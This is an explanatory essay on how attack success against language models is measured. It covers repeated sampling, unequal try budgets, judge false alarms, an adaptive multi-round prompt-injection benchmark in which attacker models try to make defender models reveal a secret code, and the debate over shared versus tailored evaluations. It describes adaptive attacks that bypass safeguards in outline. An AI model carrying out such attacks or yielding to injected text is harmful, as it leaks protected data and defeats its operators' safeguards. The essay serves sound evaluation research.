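Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. For an attack that works 2% of the time,

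$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

One paper could report 2% and another 87% for the same attack on the same model, and both would be right.

The formula assumes that every request is equally easy to attack. If each try has a 4% chance of success on half the requests and no chance on the other half, the average is still 2%, but 100 tries succeed on only 49% of requests. If attacks always succeed on 2% of requests and never on the rest, 100 tries still succeed on only 2%. A reader therefore can't convert a published one-try success rate into a many-try rate.

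Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one attack more tries than the other. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established attack on the same model. The 89% counted the best of 392 answers to each request, while the 31% counted a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

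The ranking of two attacks can reverse when both are allowed the same number of answers per request. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the first attack led the second by 32 points when the first could generate up to 25 answers per request and the second only one. When both could generate five, the first trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

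More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge has a 4% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 tries is $1-0.96^{100}$, or about 98%, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower that figure, but the problem still occurs in practice. Nguyen and colleagues sent one model 50 unaltered requests, 100 times each. The search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, and the judge model gave 50%. Some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant to the request.

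### The same defenders after one round and after fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which a language model, the defender, has a job to do and a rule to keep, such as never revealing a certain code. A second language model controls part of the text that the defender reads and tries to make it break the rule. A program, rather than a judge, checks the defender's output. The benchmark also measures the effect of extra rounds directly.

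Three models played both attacker and defender in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see earlier rounds, but the defender could not. The two columns below come from the same contests and differ only in where the scoring stops.

| Defender | Attack success, round 1 only | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

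A test that stopped after the first round would have revealed almost no weakness in any of the three. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the second column doesn't show the maximum. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly different figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, but the pattern is the same.

Repetition alone could explain part of the rise. A 1% chance of success per round would grow to about 14% over 15 independent rounds, close to Gemini's 16.8%. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. With the same number of rounds, attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and none of 36 when they couldn't. Learning from the defender's answers evidently helps attackers, at least in those scenarios.

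In another control, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the defender started afresh each round and in 31.5% when it kept the conversation from earlier rounds. The main table is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves in one long conversation.

An overall ranking would hide most of the benchmark's results. The difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 is small enough to be due to chance. In one scenario Opus lost 9 of 15 contests and the other two models lost one each, while in another Gemini lost 8 of 15 and the others lost none. Larger repeat runs confirmed both contrasts. The models' rankings agreed only weakly across scenarios (Kendall's W was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1).

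Checking by program can also make errors, such as missing a secret that the defender reveals while refusing. The scenarios involve no real tools or actions, and most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had only five contests.

### Shared suites or tests built for each defence

Schwinn and colleagues want the field to build public rankings and standard test code around open models, even if that means leaving out the newest commercial ones. They doubt that outsiders will re-test language-model defences as they re-tested image defences, because the attacks take too much computing and human effort. If they are right, a careless evaluation may go uncorrected for years, and a shared procedure is the main protection against careless evaluations.

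They also propose simpler targets. Researchers could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input, and then measure whether an attack gets the key out. They would not need a judge to identify success, and they would know in advance that a successful input exists, so an attack that fails to get the key is certainly too weak. This would restore a check that is missing for language models because they have no budget. Rando and colleagues likewise favour narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work, though they still see value in attacks on real systems when the potential harm is clear.

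*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a set of 41 behaviours on which judges' average accuracy rises from below 60% to 70%. That is still poor, and the set leaves out the behaviours that are hardest to judge, which may include some of the most important ones.

One argument for tailored testing is that fixed suites leave out parts of deployed systems, which combine a model with input filters, output filters and monitoring of users. Schwinn and colleagues concede that work on simplified targets could miss weaknesses that arise only in the whole system. A safeguard can also fit the suite too closely. Rando and colleagues give the example of a defence whose output filter resembles the judge. Such a defence may score almost perfectly and still let through harmful outputs that the judge fails to recognise.

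In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve language-model defences and showed that stronger adaptive attacks can bypass such defences. Coding agents like those AutoAdvExBench tests on image defences may reduce the effort of developing adaptive attacks, but evaluators would still need a reliable way to score the model's answers.

A shared suite is better for choosing between two training penalties, provided that both models face the same number of tries and someone has checked the judge on both. Supporting a claim that a safeguard will hold against a determined attacker also requires the tailored test. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small, noisy tests can still reveal large effects. Most of the errors described here could not explain a drop from 90% to 10% on 100 prompts, but they could explain a drop from 8% to 5%.
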